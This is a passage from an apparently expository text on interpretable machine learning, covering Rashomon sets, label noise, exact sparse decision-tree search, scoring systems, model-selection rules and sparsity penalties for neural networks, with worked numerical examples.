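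These results suggest an easy test. The analyst runs several different methods, such as logistic regression, a single decision tree and a random forest, and compares their accuracy on held-out data. If the accuracies differ clearly, the Rashomon set is probably small and a complex model may be necessary. If they are about equal, a search for a simpler model is more likely to succeed. Logistic regression and single trees are already fairly simple, so when they match the forest, the analyst already has a simpler model of equal accuracy and only needs to find out how much further it can be simplified.

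The five-point tolerance is generous, though. On the Credit Card data, even trees with randomly chosen splits met it, and a lender might care a great deal about a five-point difference.

The ratio also depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. It fell when Semenova, Rudin and Parr added irrelevant features to a breast cancer data set, because these added many useless trees to the class, and it rose when they added copies of the six most useful features. A ratio therefore means little by itself and is more useful for comparing classes or data sets measured in the same way.

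An earlier version of the work, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), uses such a comparison to decide how large a class to use. On all 52 data sets, deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials at first reduced the best model's error, while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew. After a certain point, the error barely changed and the ratio fell. The class at that point was often a good choice, because larger classes added mostly bad models.

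### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

An analyst can sometimes expect a simple model to do well even before running any methods. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years may depend on finding a job, which can't be known from records made on the day of release. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of randomness in the outcome, called label noise, leads to simpler models in four steps.

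Noise first makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and noise then flips 20% of the outcomes at random. The model's error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of the loss on a single case is e(1 − e) for an error rate e, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

A more variable loss is harder to estimate from a sample. Semenova and colleagues bound the gap between a model's true error and its training error, and the main term of the bound is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the loss and n is the number of examples. In the example, this term grows by 46%. A flexible model is then more likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample that don't recur in new cases.

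The third step depends on the analyst. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, shows that the large model does worse on new cases, so the analyst raises the complexity penalty or chooses a smaller class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by randomly flipping labels in four real data sets. As they added noise, cross-validation selected shallower trees and, for boosted trees, fewer of them.

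Finally, the smaller class tends to have a higher Rashomon ratio, because an extra level of tests creates many more bad trees than good ones. The ratio fell on all 14 data sets as the trees grew from one to seven tests deep. A similar ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions, fell on six data sets as linear models grew from one feature to four. Since good models make up a larger share of the smaller class, the covering argument applies again, and an even simpler model may be equally accurate. The evidence that the smaller class is accurate comes from cross-validation rather than the higher ratio, because the tolerance is relative to the best model in that class.

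Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simplification to expect. If chance flips each label with probability ρ, an error rate of e becomes (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ on average. The added ρ is the same for every model and doesn't affect which one wins. Minimising

noisy error + λ × complexity

therefore selects the same model as minimising

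clean error + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × complexity.

With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and 20% of labels flipped, the effective penalty is 0.0167, so an extra leaf has to correct 1.67% of the clean labels instead of 1%. With 40% flipped, it has to correct 5%.

The same formula shows why noise can enlarge the Rashomon set. Two models with errors of 10% and 14% on clean labels have errors of 26% and 28.4% after the flips, so a three-point tolerance that excluded the worse model now includes it. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, the number of good trees increased on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments, and that their theory does not yet include a lower bound.

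The process behind the data may be complex even when a simpler model is equally accurate. Noise hides detail when there are too few examples to recover it, and more examples can justify a larger model.

### The FICO credit data

FICO released its credit data in 2018 for a competition to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated for a person to follow. The data set records 23 features of people's credit histories and whether they defaulted on a loan. The organisers thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, use the data to argue that a model can be both.

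| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Apart from the random forest, the models' accuracies are within two points of each other, about as much as a single model's accuracy varied between test sets. The most accurate model is also interpretable. It adds up points within groups of related features, such as past delinquencies, and then combines the group scores.

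Smaller models do about as well. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72% on both training and test data and took 8.1 seconds to find. A generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, reached 72.3% with 11 features. In slides for their paper on noise, Boner and colleagues list a tree with five leaves that matches black-box accuracy on the FICO data, and trees with four to ten leaves that do so on seven other data sets about credit or re-offending.

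The models reach this accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the data on the share of available revolving credit each person used, logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, but the two-layer model's barely changed. Such differences between equally accurate models are typical of a large Rashomon set, and they support the argument that the set is likely to include a simple model.

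### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict

Rudin and colleagues conclude that for most noisy tabular data there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They add that researchers have had to compile special collections of hard data sets because the methods rarely differ much on ordinary ones. Breiman's comparisons of single trees and forests seem to contradict this. Rudin replies that Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks one split at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. A good small tree may therefore exist even when CART's tree is poor. Linear models are also a weak test of whether a simple model can be accurate, since, unlike additive models, they can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

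Rudin first noticed that simpler models can match complex ones while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, whatever the team tried. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed data set would not show.

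Rudin and colleagues also describe where the claim fails. If a complicated rule determines every outcome without chance, very few models may fit well. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever an odd number of ten switches are on, and all 1,024 settings are equally common. If a tree reaches a leaf without testing every switch, the lamp is lit in half of that leaf's settings, so the leaf's prediction is right only half the time. A perfect tree therefore needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 settings. The rule can be stated in one short sentence, so a simple model exists, but it is not a tree.

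A trade-off is also likely when a developer tries to imitate an existing black box with a simpler model. The black box gives a definite output for every input, so its outputs contain no noise that the simpler model can leave out. A bank might find a seven-leaf tree that predicts defaults as well as its neural network, but no small tree that reproduces the network's decisions.

Images and language are the largest exception. A photograph of a chair has a fixed correct label, so a model with enough capacity can get nearly every label right, and very large neural networks perform best in both fields. Data without noise don't always require a complex model, however. Almost any method does well on the handwritten digits in MNIST, because the classes are far apart.

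Rudin is an author of all the work described so far that supports the claim, so results from other groups are important. Some of them show large performance gaps between simpler and more complex models, even on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

| Data set | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
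|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |

On CR and AD, the best simple model scores within 0.03 of boosted trees, but on GE it scores 0.19 lower. Rudin could answer that better simple models exist. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to have readable intermediate features, almost closed the gap on GE with a score of 0.634, but scored only 0.878 on CO.

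Results are more favourable for tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that can make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies one so that each prediction comes from explicit weights on the training examples. Across 55 data sets, the modified model's average accuracy was 82.87%, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the original, and the difference in performance was not statistically significant. But this is a weaker kind of interpretability than a seven-leaf tree offers, because although a person can see which training examples counted towards a prediction, a large network still computes how similar the examples are.

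### What a benchmark of interpretable methods found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, 79 with yes-or-no outcomes and 137 with numerical ones. The benchmark shows whether accuracy depends on the kind of interpretable model an analyst chooses, but it can't show whether interpretable models match black boxes because it included none.

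For yes-or-no outcomes, most methods performed so similarly that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. The exceptions were explainable boosting machines (additive models that can also include interactions between pairs of features), which had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which did badly. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best from properties of each data set, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, but rarely did better than guessing the average. An analyst with a new classification problem still has to run several methods, as the test from 2022 requires.

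For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines ranked first, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind. Plain linear models were near the bottom. Among linear models, adding squares and products of the features improved accuracy but made the model much longer. The short formulas from symbolic regression show that this extra length isn't always necessary.

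Symbolic regression did relatively worse as the number of examples grew. Longer training didn't help, and the formulas stayed very short even on large data sets. Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among formulas penalised complexity too heavily. If so, the penalty made the formulas less accurate than they could have been with the same data.

An algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. The longer training time is a reason to check the likely benefit before running the search.

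### When to expect a simple model to be enough

The case for simple models is strongest for tabular data with a yes-or-no outcome that depends heavily on chance, such as loan default, re-offending or readmission to hospital. It is weaker for numerical outcomes that depend on the inputs in complicated ways, and for tabular data where the best black box predicts almost perfectly and a small tree does not. For images and language, a model small enough to read in full will probably be less accurate.

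For noisy tabular data, Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting black-box models first to get a baseline, then trying to match it with recent interpretable methods. They suggest starting with sparse additive models, because good trees are harder to find. If the gap in accuracy is no larger than the variation between test sets, as on the FICO data, there is little reason to keep the black box. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable model.

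## Fitting small models and choosing among the results

The penalty weight λ expresses this decision as a number. Suppose a lender has three candidate trees with 4, 7 and 15 leaves, which misclassify 12.0%, 10.5% and 10.0% of cases respectively. The table gives each tree's penalised total (error + λ × number of leaves) for three values of λ.

| λ | 4 leaves | 7 leaves | 15 leaves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
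| 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.250 | 4 leaves |
| 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.160 | 7 leaves |
| 0.0005 | 0.1220 | 0.1085 | 0.1075 | 15 leaves |

The four-leaf and seven-leaf trees tie when 0.120 + 4λ = 0.105 + 7λ, so λ = 0.015/3 = 0.005. The seven-leaf and 15-leaf trees tie when 0.105 + 7λ = 0.100 + 15λ, so λ = 0.005/8 = 0.000625. The four-leaf tree therefore has the lowest penalised score when λ is above 0.005, the seven-leaf tree when λ is between 0.000625 and 0.005, and the 15-leaf tree when λ is below 0.000625.

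λ is therefore the error that a new leaf must remove to be worth adding. With 1,000 cases and a λ of 0.004, each extra leaf has to correct at least four cases on average. The step from four leaves to seven corrects five per leaf, but the step from seven to 15 corrects fewer than one.

Some good trees are never selected, whatever the value of λ. Suppose there is also a tree with ten leaves and an error of 10.4%. It belongs to the accuracy-complexity front, because every more accurate tree is larger and every smaller tree is less accurate. But its three extra leaves over the seven-leaf tree remove only 0.03 percentage points of error each, while the next five remove 0.08 each. Any λ low enough to justify the first three also justifies the next five, so lowering λ changes the selected tree from seven leaves directly to 15. An analyst who wants the best tree with at most ten leaves has to set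 that limit directly.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

CART and other greedy algorithms, which pick one split at a time, usually judge a split by how well it separates the classes rather than by how many errors it removes. Suppose a group contains 80 people who repaid and 20 who defaulted, and a split puts 40 of the repayers on one side and everyone else on the other. The tree still predicts repayment on both sides, so it still makes 20 mistakes, but the split is useful because it concentrates the defaulters in a smaller group. CART measures this improvement with Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p repaid. The split lowers the average impurity from 0.32 to 0.27.

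CART grows a large tree and then prunes it. It finds the branch whose removal adds the least error per leaf removed, replaces that branch with a single leaf, and repeats. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, and λ determines which one to keep.

Pruning can't repair a bad first split. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations of valve positions are equally common. A tree with four leaves predicts every failure, but testing one valve alone doesn't help, because half the machines fail whether that valve is open or closed. If a temperature reading matches the outcome in 60% of cases, whatever the valve positions, a greedy algorithm tests temperature first. It then has to test both valves on each side of that split, so a perfect tree needs eight leaves. Pruning works from the bottom up and can't remove the temperature test at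 the top.

The same thing happens on Monk 2, a standard test problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a 16-leaf tree from CART beside a 9-leaf tree from an exact search, which finds the best possible balance between error and number of leaves.

van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 data sets. With the same depth limit, the exact trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. With no depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than exact trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether exact search improves accuracy, largely because some gave CART the same depth limit and others let it grow freely. The main benefit of exact search is a smaller tree for the same accuracy.

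More data doesn't remove this advantage. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from known trees with eight leaves, CART with the same depth limit stayed at 98% accuracy however many examples it had. Without the limit it reached 100%, but used 11 leaves. Exact search overfit small samples when the researchers didn't tune the tree's size, but with tuning it was less prone to overfitting than CART.

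### How exact search discards whole families of trees

An exact search can't check every tree one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, an algorithm that finds the best tree and proves it is the best after examining a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

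GOSDT works with partial trees, in which some leaves are final and the search may still split the others. At best, further splits will remove every mistake from the open leaves. The mistakes in the final leaves will remain, and the number of leaves can only grow. Every tree that grows from the partial tree therefore has a total of at least

error from the final leaves + λ × current number of leaves.

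Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far is the lender's four-leaf tree, with a total of 0.160. If the final leaves of a five-leaf partial tree misclassify 11.5% of all cases, its lower bound is 0.115 + 0.05 = 0.165, so GOSDT discards it and every tree that could grow from it. If they misclassify only 10.5%, the bound is 0.155, and the partial tree itself might still have a lower total than the lender's tree. But any extension adds at least one leaf, which raises the bound to at least 0.165, so GOSDT can discard all the extensions.

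Other bounds narrow the search further. Each leaf adds λ to the total, so no tree with more than 16 leaves can beat a total of 0.160. Splitting a node into two leaves must reduce the error by at least λ, because otherwise merging them would lower the total. If several applicants have identical records but different outcomes, every tree misclassifies some of them, so GOSDT adds those unavoidable errors to the bound.

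GOSDT also solves the problem only once for each group of applicants, because the best way to split a group doesn't depend on how the search reached it. For example, testing income and then age can lead to the same group as testing age and then income. GOSDT keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best total and stops when the two meet. If the analyst stops it sooner, the gap between the bounds shows how much better an undiscovered tree could be, a guarantee that CART doesn't give.

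The method needs yes-or-no features, so it turns a number such as income into a series of thresholds. Using fewer thresholds saves time but can exclude the best tree. Lin and colleagues construct an example in which one common shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The number of features limits exact search more than the number of cases does. With a newer exact algorithm, van der Linden and colleagues needed seconds to fit trees of depth four to 100,000 synthetic cases with 100 features, but more than two hours with 300 features.

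### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights, which a person can apply by adding up points. For example, a lender might give two points for a missed payment, two for using more than 80% of the available credit and one for a short credit history, then estimate the chance of default as 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)). The estimated chance is 12% for an applicant with one point, 50% for three points and 88% for five.

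RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin introduced in 2017, finds such models by minimising the logistic loss plus λ times the number of nonzero weights. The weights must be whole numbers in a small range. Like GOSDT, RiskSLIM can prove how close its answer is to the best one.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is much quicker but can badly distort the model. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 round to 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the model loses three of its four features. Multiplying by 2.5 first gives 1, 1, 1 and 3, which preserves the proportions. FasterRisk, a later method, finds a collection of good sparse models with ordinary weights and tries many multipliers for each before rounding. It lacks the proof of optimality, but it is faster and gives the user several scoring systems to choose from.

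### Choosing from the accuracy-complexity front

An analyst who doesn't want to fix λ in advance can fit the best model of each size and compare their errors on cases held back from training. Training error shouldn't be used for this, since it is nearly always lower for a larger tree.

One common rule picks the smallest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the lender's error rates come from 2,000 held-back cases, the standard error for the 15-leaf tree is √(0.1 × 0.9/2000), or 0.7 percentage points. The seven-leaf tree is the smallest within that distance, so the rule selects it. With only 200 cases, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the four-leaf tree also qualifies.

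Cross-validation can also be used to choose λ, or a limit on depth or size. van der Linden and colleagues compared five such methods and found no significant difference in accuracy, but all five did better than no tuning. They also warn against setting λ to 1/n to get trees with at most n leaves, which Lin and colleagues did in their experiments. If n is 10, λ is 0.1, and even a perfect tree with ten leaves has a total of 1.0. A single leaf that always predicts the more common of two outcomes has a total of at most 0.6, so minimising the total would rule out the perfect tree.

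Symbolic regression usually produces a front with the most accurate formula at each length. One widely used rule takes the formula with the largest drop in log error per unit of added complexity. Each formula's score is

(ln(previous error) − ln(error)) / (complexity − previous complexity),

where the previous formula is the next simpler one on the front. In this invented example, complexity is the number of nodes.

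| Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | – |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the seven-node formula. The rule uses logarithms, so only proportional improvements matter, and changing the units of the outcome has no effect. It works best when the data contain little noise, because the error then drops sharply when the search reaches the right formula.

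It can also choose too simple a formula. If the three-node formula had an error of 0.5, it would score 1.04 and the seven-node formula only 0.40, even though the longer formula has a fifth of the error. By default, PySR, a popular symbolic regression program, guards against this by considering only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here that limit would be 0.135, which would rule out the three-node formula.

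When outcomes are noisy, the error can't fall close to zero, and the rule tends to select the model that gives the first large improvement. Suppose a single leaf errs on 30% of the lender's cases. The step to four leaves then scores 0.31 and the step to seven only 0.04, so the rule selects the four-leaf tree. That tree's 12% error is also within the limit of 1.5 times the lowest error, which is 15% here. A lender who values the seven-leaf tree's extra 1.5 percentage points of accuracy should use λ or the standard-error rule instead.

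### Shortening the formulas after the search

A search often produces formulas with parts that have almost no effect, so they look more complex than they need to be. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that shortens every formula on the front before the analyst chooses one. The method looks for constants that could take a simpler value without making the predictions worse.

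If the search finds ax + b·e^(cx), where x is always well above zero and the fitted value of c is −80, the exponential term is practically zero for every case. Letting c go to minus infinity removes the term, whereas setting c to zero would leave the constant b behind. The method therefore tests whether each constant could be infinite as well as whether it could be zero. It also tests whether two constants could be equal or negatives of each other, and looks for constants that the data can't determine separately, such as two that appear only as a product.

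The method then makes each proposed change, combines any leftover constants and refits the formula. It estimates the error on new cases by cross-validation and rejects any change that raises this error by more than 10%. If several changes pass and their errors are too close to separate, it chooses among them using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of constants. The process repeats until no change passes. Since the 10% tolerance applies to each step, the error could rise by more than 10% in total.

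An example from Guidetti and colleagues shows why the test uses new cases. One formula contained a fraction whose denominator came close to zero, which let the formula follow individual data points. The information criterion strongly favoured keeping the fraction, but removing it reduced the cross-validated error from about 2.5 to 0.02.

They also tested the method on fronts from six symbolic regression runs, using artificial data with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant. They measured error against the true, noise-free function. With 100 examples of the first function, shortening reduced the error for 70% of the changed formulas at the lowest noise level and for 96% at the highest. With 50 examples of a second function, it helped about half the time, no better than chance, but with 1,000 examples it helped 91% of the time.

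The method makes one change at a time and never revisits earlier ones, so an early change can prevent a better result later. Doubling the number of constants in the starting formula makes the method take roughly 12 times as long. Since the true functions were artificial, the tests don't show how often the method would help with real measurements.

### Listing every near-optimal tree

A front shows one model at each size, although many others may be almost as good. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, which lists every tree whose penalised total is at most 1 + ε times the lowest. With a λ of 0.004, the lender's seven-leaf tree has a total of 0.133. If that is the lowest and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.146, so the four-leaf tree is on the list and the 15-leaf tree is not.

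TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the lowest total. It then searches again and discards a partial tree only if its lower bound exceeds the limit. It also drops the rules that apply only to the best tree, such as the requirement that two sibling leaves remove at least λ of error, because a near-optimal tree may contain a split that removes slightly less than λ. Finally, it assembles the trees from the subtrees that remain. Many trees share subtrees and have equal totals, so TreeFARMS stores each subtree once and groups the trees by total.

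On the COMPAS data about re-arrest, the search took about three seconds with a λ of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1. The number of trees found depends heavily on these settings. With a λ of 0.005 and an ε of 0.15, Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees, too many to store individually, so they draw random samples from the compact form.

They also tried to find good trees by training other methods on many random subsets of the data. On Monk 2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct trees in the same time, and the other methods found about 20,000, most of them outside the limit for near-optimal trees. An analyst who retrains a model many times may therefore see only a small, unrepresentative part of the Rashomon set.

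With the full list, an analyst can add requirements after training, such as that a higher income never counts against an applicant, and look for a tree that meets them. The analyst can also use the list to assess how robust the choice is. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes a share s of the cases, the best tree for the rest is still on the original list as long as ε is at least 2s divided by the lowest total. If the lowest total is 0.16, an ε of 0.125 is enough to keep that tree on the list when any 1% of the cases are removed.

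Several newer methods are faster. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduced RESPLIT, which searches for good upper parts of trees, then completes them with TreeFARMS. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and keep the best ones. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, quickly completes a tree below each possible split and drops the split if the result exceeds the limit. These results are for COMPAS with 44 yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of five.

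| Method | Time, seconds | Peak memory, MB | Guaranteed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS | 65.08 | 3,742 | Yes |
| RESPLIT | 11.90 | 160 | No |
| SORTeD | 7.23 | 164 | Yes |
| PRAXIS | 0.09 | 130 | No |

PRAXIS can miss a tree if its quick completion is much worse than the best one, but wherever Heile and colleagues could compare its output with the complete list, it found more than 98% of the trees on average, and all of them on COMPAS. On credit data with 225 features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds and SORTeD took 18 hours, while TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

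### What the list shows about variable importance

A common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values and see how much the model's error rises, but the result applies only to that model. With the full list of near-optimal trees, an analyst can measure the variable's importance in each tree and report the minimum and maximum. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call this range "model class reliance". A high minimum means that every good tree relies heavily on the variable, and a low maximum means that none does.

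On COMPAS, Xin and colleagues found that features based on the number of prior offences generally had high maximum importance across the near-optimal trees. A high maximum doesn't show that every good tree needs the feature. Several of these features are thresholds on the same count, and one may be able to replace another.

The result was clearer in a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features that record how often a person goes to bars had the highest minimum and maximum values, so every good tree relied on them, as one would expect.

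The two ends of the range are also more reliable than an average over the list. McTavish and colleagues found that near-optimal COMPAS trees often represent the same function in different forms. An average counts such a function several times, but the duplicates don't affect the minimum or maximum, because scrambling a variable changes the error of equivalent trees by the same amount. When a list is too long to check in full, a sample can estimate the range, though the estimate may be narrower than the true range and can't be wider. A quarter of the trees was usually enough in these experiments.

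### Choosing by how fast people can use the model

When many models are equally accurate, the analyst can also ask people which is easiest to use. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's response times in place of a complexity measure. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M),

where the first factor is high if the model fits the data X well, and the second is higher for models that people can simulate faster. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a loss plus a penalty, so this is the usual penalised objective with a penalty that comes from experiments.

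Testing every model on people would be too expensive, so the researchers first collected accurate models by computer. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three data sets: an artificial one, one on whether mushrooms are poisonous, and a census one on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained 250 neural networks on a fourth data set, about types of forest. They accepted mushroom trees with at least 95% accuracy and census trees with at least 80%, although trees could reach 100% and 83% respectively.

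They then checked whether four common proxies agreed on the simplest model: the number of nodes, the number of features used, the average path length and the average number of different features on a path. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked very low by another, so optimising the wrong proxy could lead to a poor choice. Measuring the right proxy on a small sample of cases was often better than measuring the wrong one exactly. This supports testing people on a few examples, even if their response times are noisy.

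For the experiments with people, the researchers recruited graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, nine for the mushroom trees and seven for the census trees. Each participant saw a drawing of a tree and the relevant facts about a case, and had to work out the tree's prediction. There were eight questions for each tree. After each round, a statistical model used the results to estimate response times for the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times to answer. It then selected a tree that was likely to have a short response time or whose estimate was still uncertain. The search lasted ten rounds.

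Response times fell over the rounds on both data sets. The mushroom search ended with a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while the census search ended with one with the fewest features. The search had no access to these measures, so the results suggest that the best proxy depends on the task.

The evidence is weak, however, because there were so few participants and none of the differences was statistically significant. Practice could also have made people faster. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and the average response time fell by only about two seconds, much less than in the main experiment. But one person's results can't show how much the others improved through practice.

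Lage and colleagues had first tried to use paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They couldn't easily bring the same workers back for each round, so different people tested each tree. In a pilot, 33 people tested a tree with medium-length paths and 24 tested one with long paths. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of about three and two seconds, which was too close to tell which tree was easier. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 and 30.3 seconds. A full search with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000, and the researchers decided that workers differed too much for it to be worthwhile.

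Their 500 trees may also have been a poor sample of those available. They came from repeated runs of a greedy algorithm with random settings, and Xin and colleagues later found that repeated training misses most near-optimal trees. A researcher could now start from a complete list, discard the trees that are clearly too large, and time people on a varied selection of the rest. Speed alone would still not be enough to choose among them. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could simulate a small, visible model more easily but were worse at correcting its unusual mistakes.

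### Reporting a range instead of a single answer

Selecting one model by any rule can hide the others. If the lender's chosen tree doesn't test income, readers may conclude that income is unrelated to default, although another tree with the same error might rely on it heavily. Li, Barnard and Deng argue in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* that explaining a single model can be misleading for this reason.

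The lender can still use one tree for its decisions, and an applicant who wants to know why a loan was refused needs to see that tree. The lender can also report the range of each variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, which a researcher needs when studying what predicts default. Suppose scrambling missed payments raises the error by 3 to 6 percentage points across the near-optimal trees, and scrambling income raises it by 0 to 4. Every tree in the set then relies on missed payments, but only some rely on income.

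The lender may not need the full list to find them. Li and colleagues propose a method that looks for a small set of near-optimal models with very different variable importances. On an artificial task and five real data sets, it found ranges of importance at least about as wide as those from exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. It also works with models other than trees.

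The ranges still depend on the analyst's choices. A larger ε admits more trees and can only widen a range, while a larger λ may exclude the trees that use a particular variable. A range for small trees may not hold for linear models or neural networks with the same accuracy. A range also describes only how models use a variable to predict, and Xin and colleagues warn against treating the trees as causal. Income could be important in every good tree even if raising someone's income would not make them more likely to repay.

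## Training neural networks under a complexity penalty

An exact search can compare trees leaf by leaf because each leaf either exists or doesn't. A neural network's weights can take any value in a range, so training adjusts them gradually. For each weight, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the objective would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then changes every weight slightly to lower the objective, and repeats this many thousands of times. A complexity penalty affects this process only if small changes in the weights change the penalty.

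### Why a count of nonzero weights gives no gradient

The most direct penalty on a network's size is its number of nonzero weights, called L0. A weight of 0.01 adds as much to this count as a weight of 0.8, and the count changes only when a weight reaches exactly zero. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so it gives no information about which weights to remove. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because there are about a million ways to choose which of 20 weights to keep, and each extra weight doubles that number.

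L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, has a gradient. It pushes every nonzero weight towards zero at the same rate, however small the weight is. The push from L2 weakens as a weight shrinks, so L2 makes weights small but rarely zero. L1 also gives a lower penalty to the more readable of two networks that differ only by a rotation, whereas L2 penalises both equally.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* that L1 has the drawback of also shrinking the weights the network needs. Suppose the loss for a single weight is half its squared distance from the value that fits the data best, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the weight's final value under each penalty.

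| Best-fitting value | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

L1 and L0 both remove the least important weight, but L1 also takes 0.5 off each of the others. A developer can undo this shrinkage by deleting the zero weights and retraining the rest without the penalty. Under L1, ordinary gradient steps tend to carry a weight back and forth across zero instead of stopping there, so developers usually set very small weights to zero themselves.

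### Random gates

Louizos and colleagues avoid the shrinkage by separating a weight's size from whether the network uses it. They multiply each weight by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random during training. Training adjusts the chance that each gate is open, and the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. These chances can change gradually, unlike a count, so the penalty has a gradient.

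The loss needs a gradient as well, and a gate that could only be open or shut would not give it one. The gates can therefore also be partly open. For each gate, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1. With the settings that Louizos and colleagues use as an illustration, it then calculates

s = σ(2(ln u − ln(1 − u) + a))

gate = 1.2s − 0.1, with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1.

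Here σ(x) is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a is a number that training adjusts for each gate. If a is 0, a draw of 0.1 shuts the gate, 0.5 leaves it half open, and 0.9 opens it fully. The chance that the gate is at least partly open is about σ(a + 1.2), which is 77% when a is 0 and 14% when a is −3. After training, the gate takes the fixed value 1.2σ(a) − 0.1, with the same limits. A weight is then removed if its a is −3 and keeps its full size if its a is 3.

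Several weights can share a gate. Louizos and colleagues gave each neuron a single gate in their experiments, so training removed whole neurons. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies the method to networks that model how materials respond to stress, because many active weights can make an accurate model hard to interpret.

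### Keeping only the largest weights

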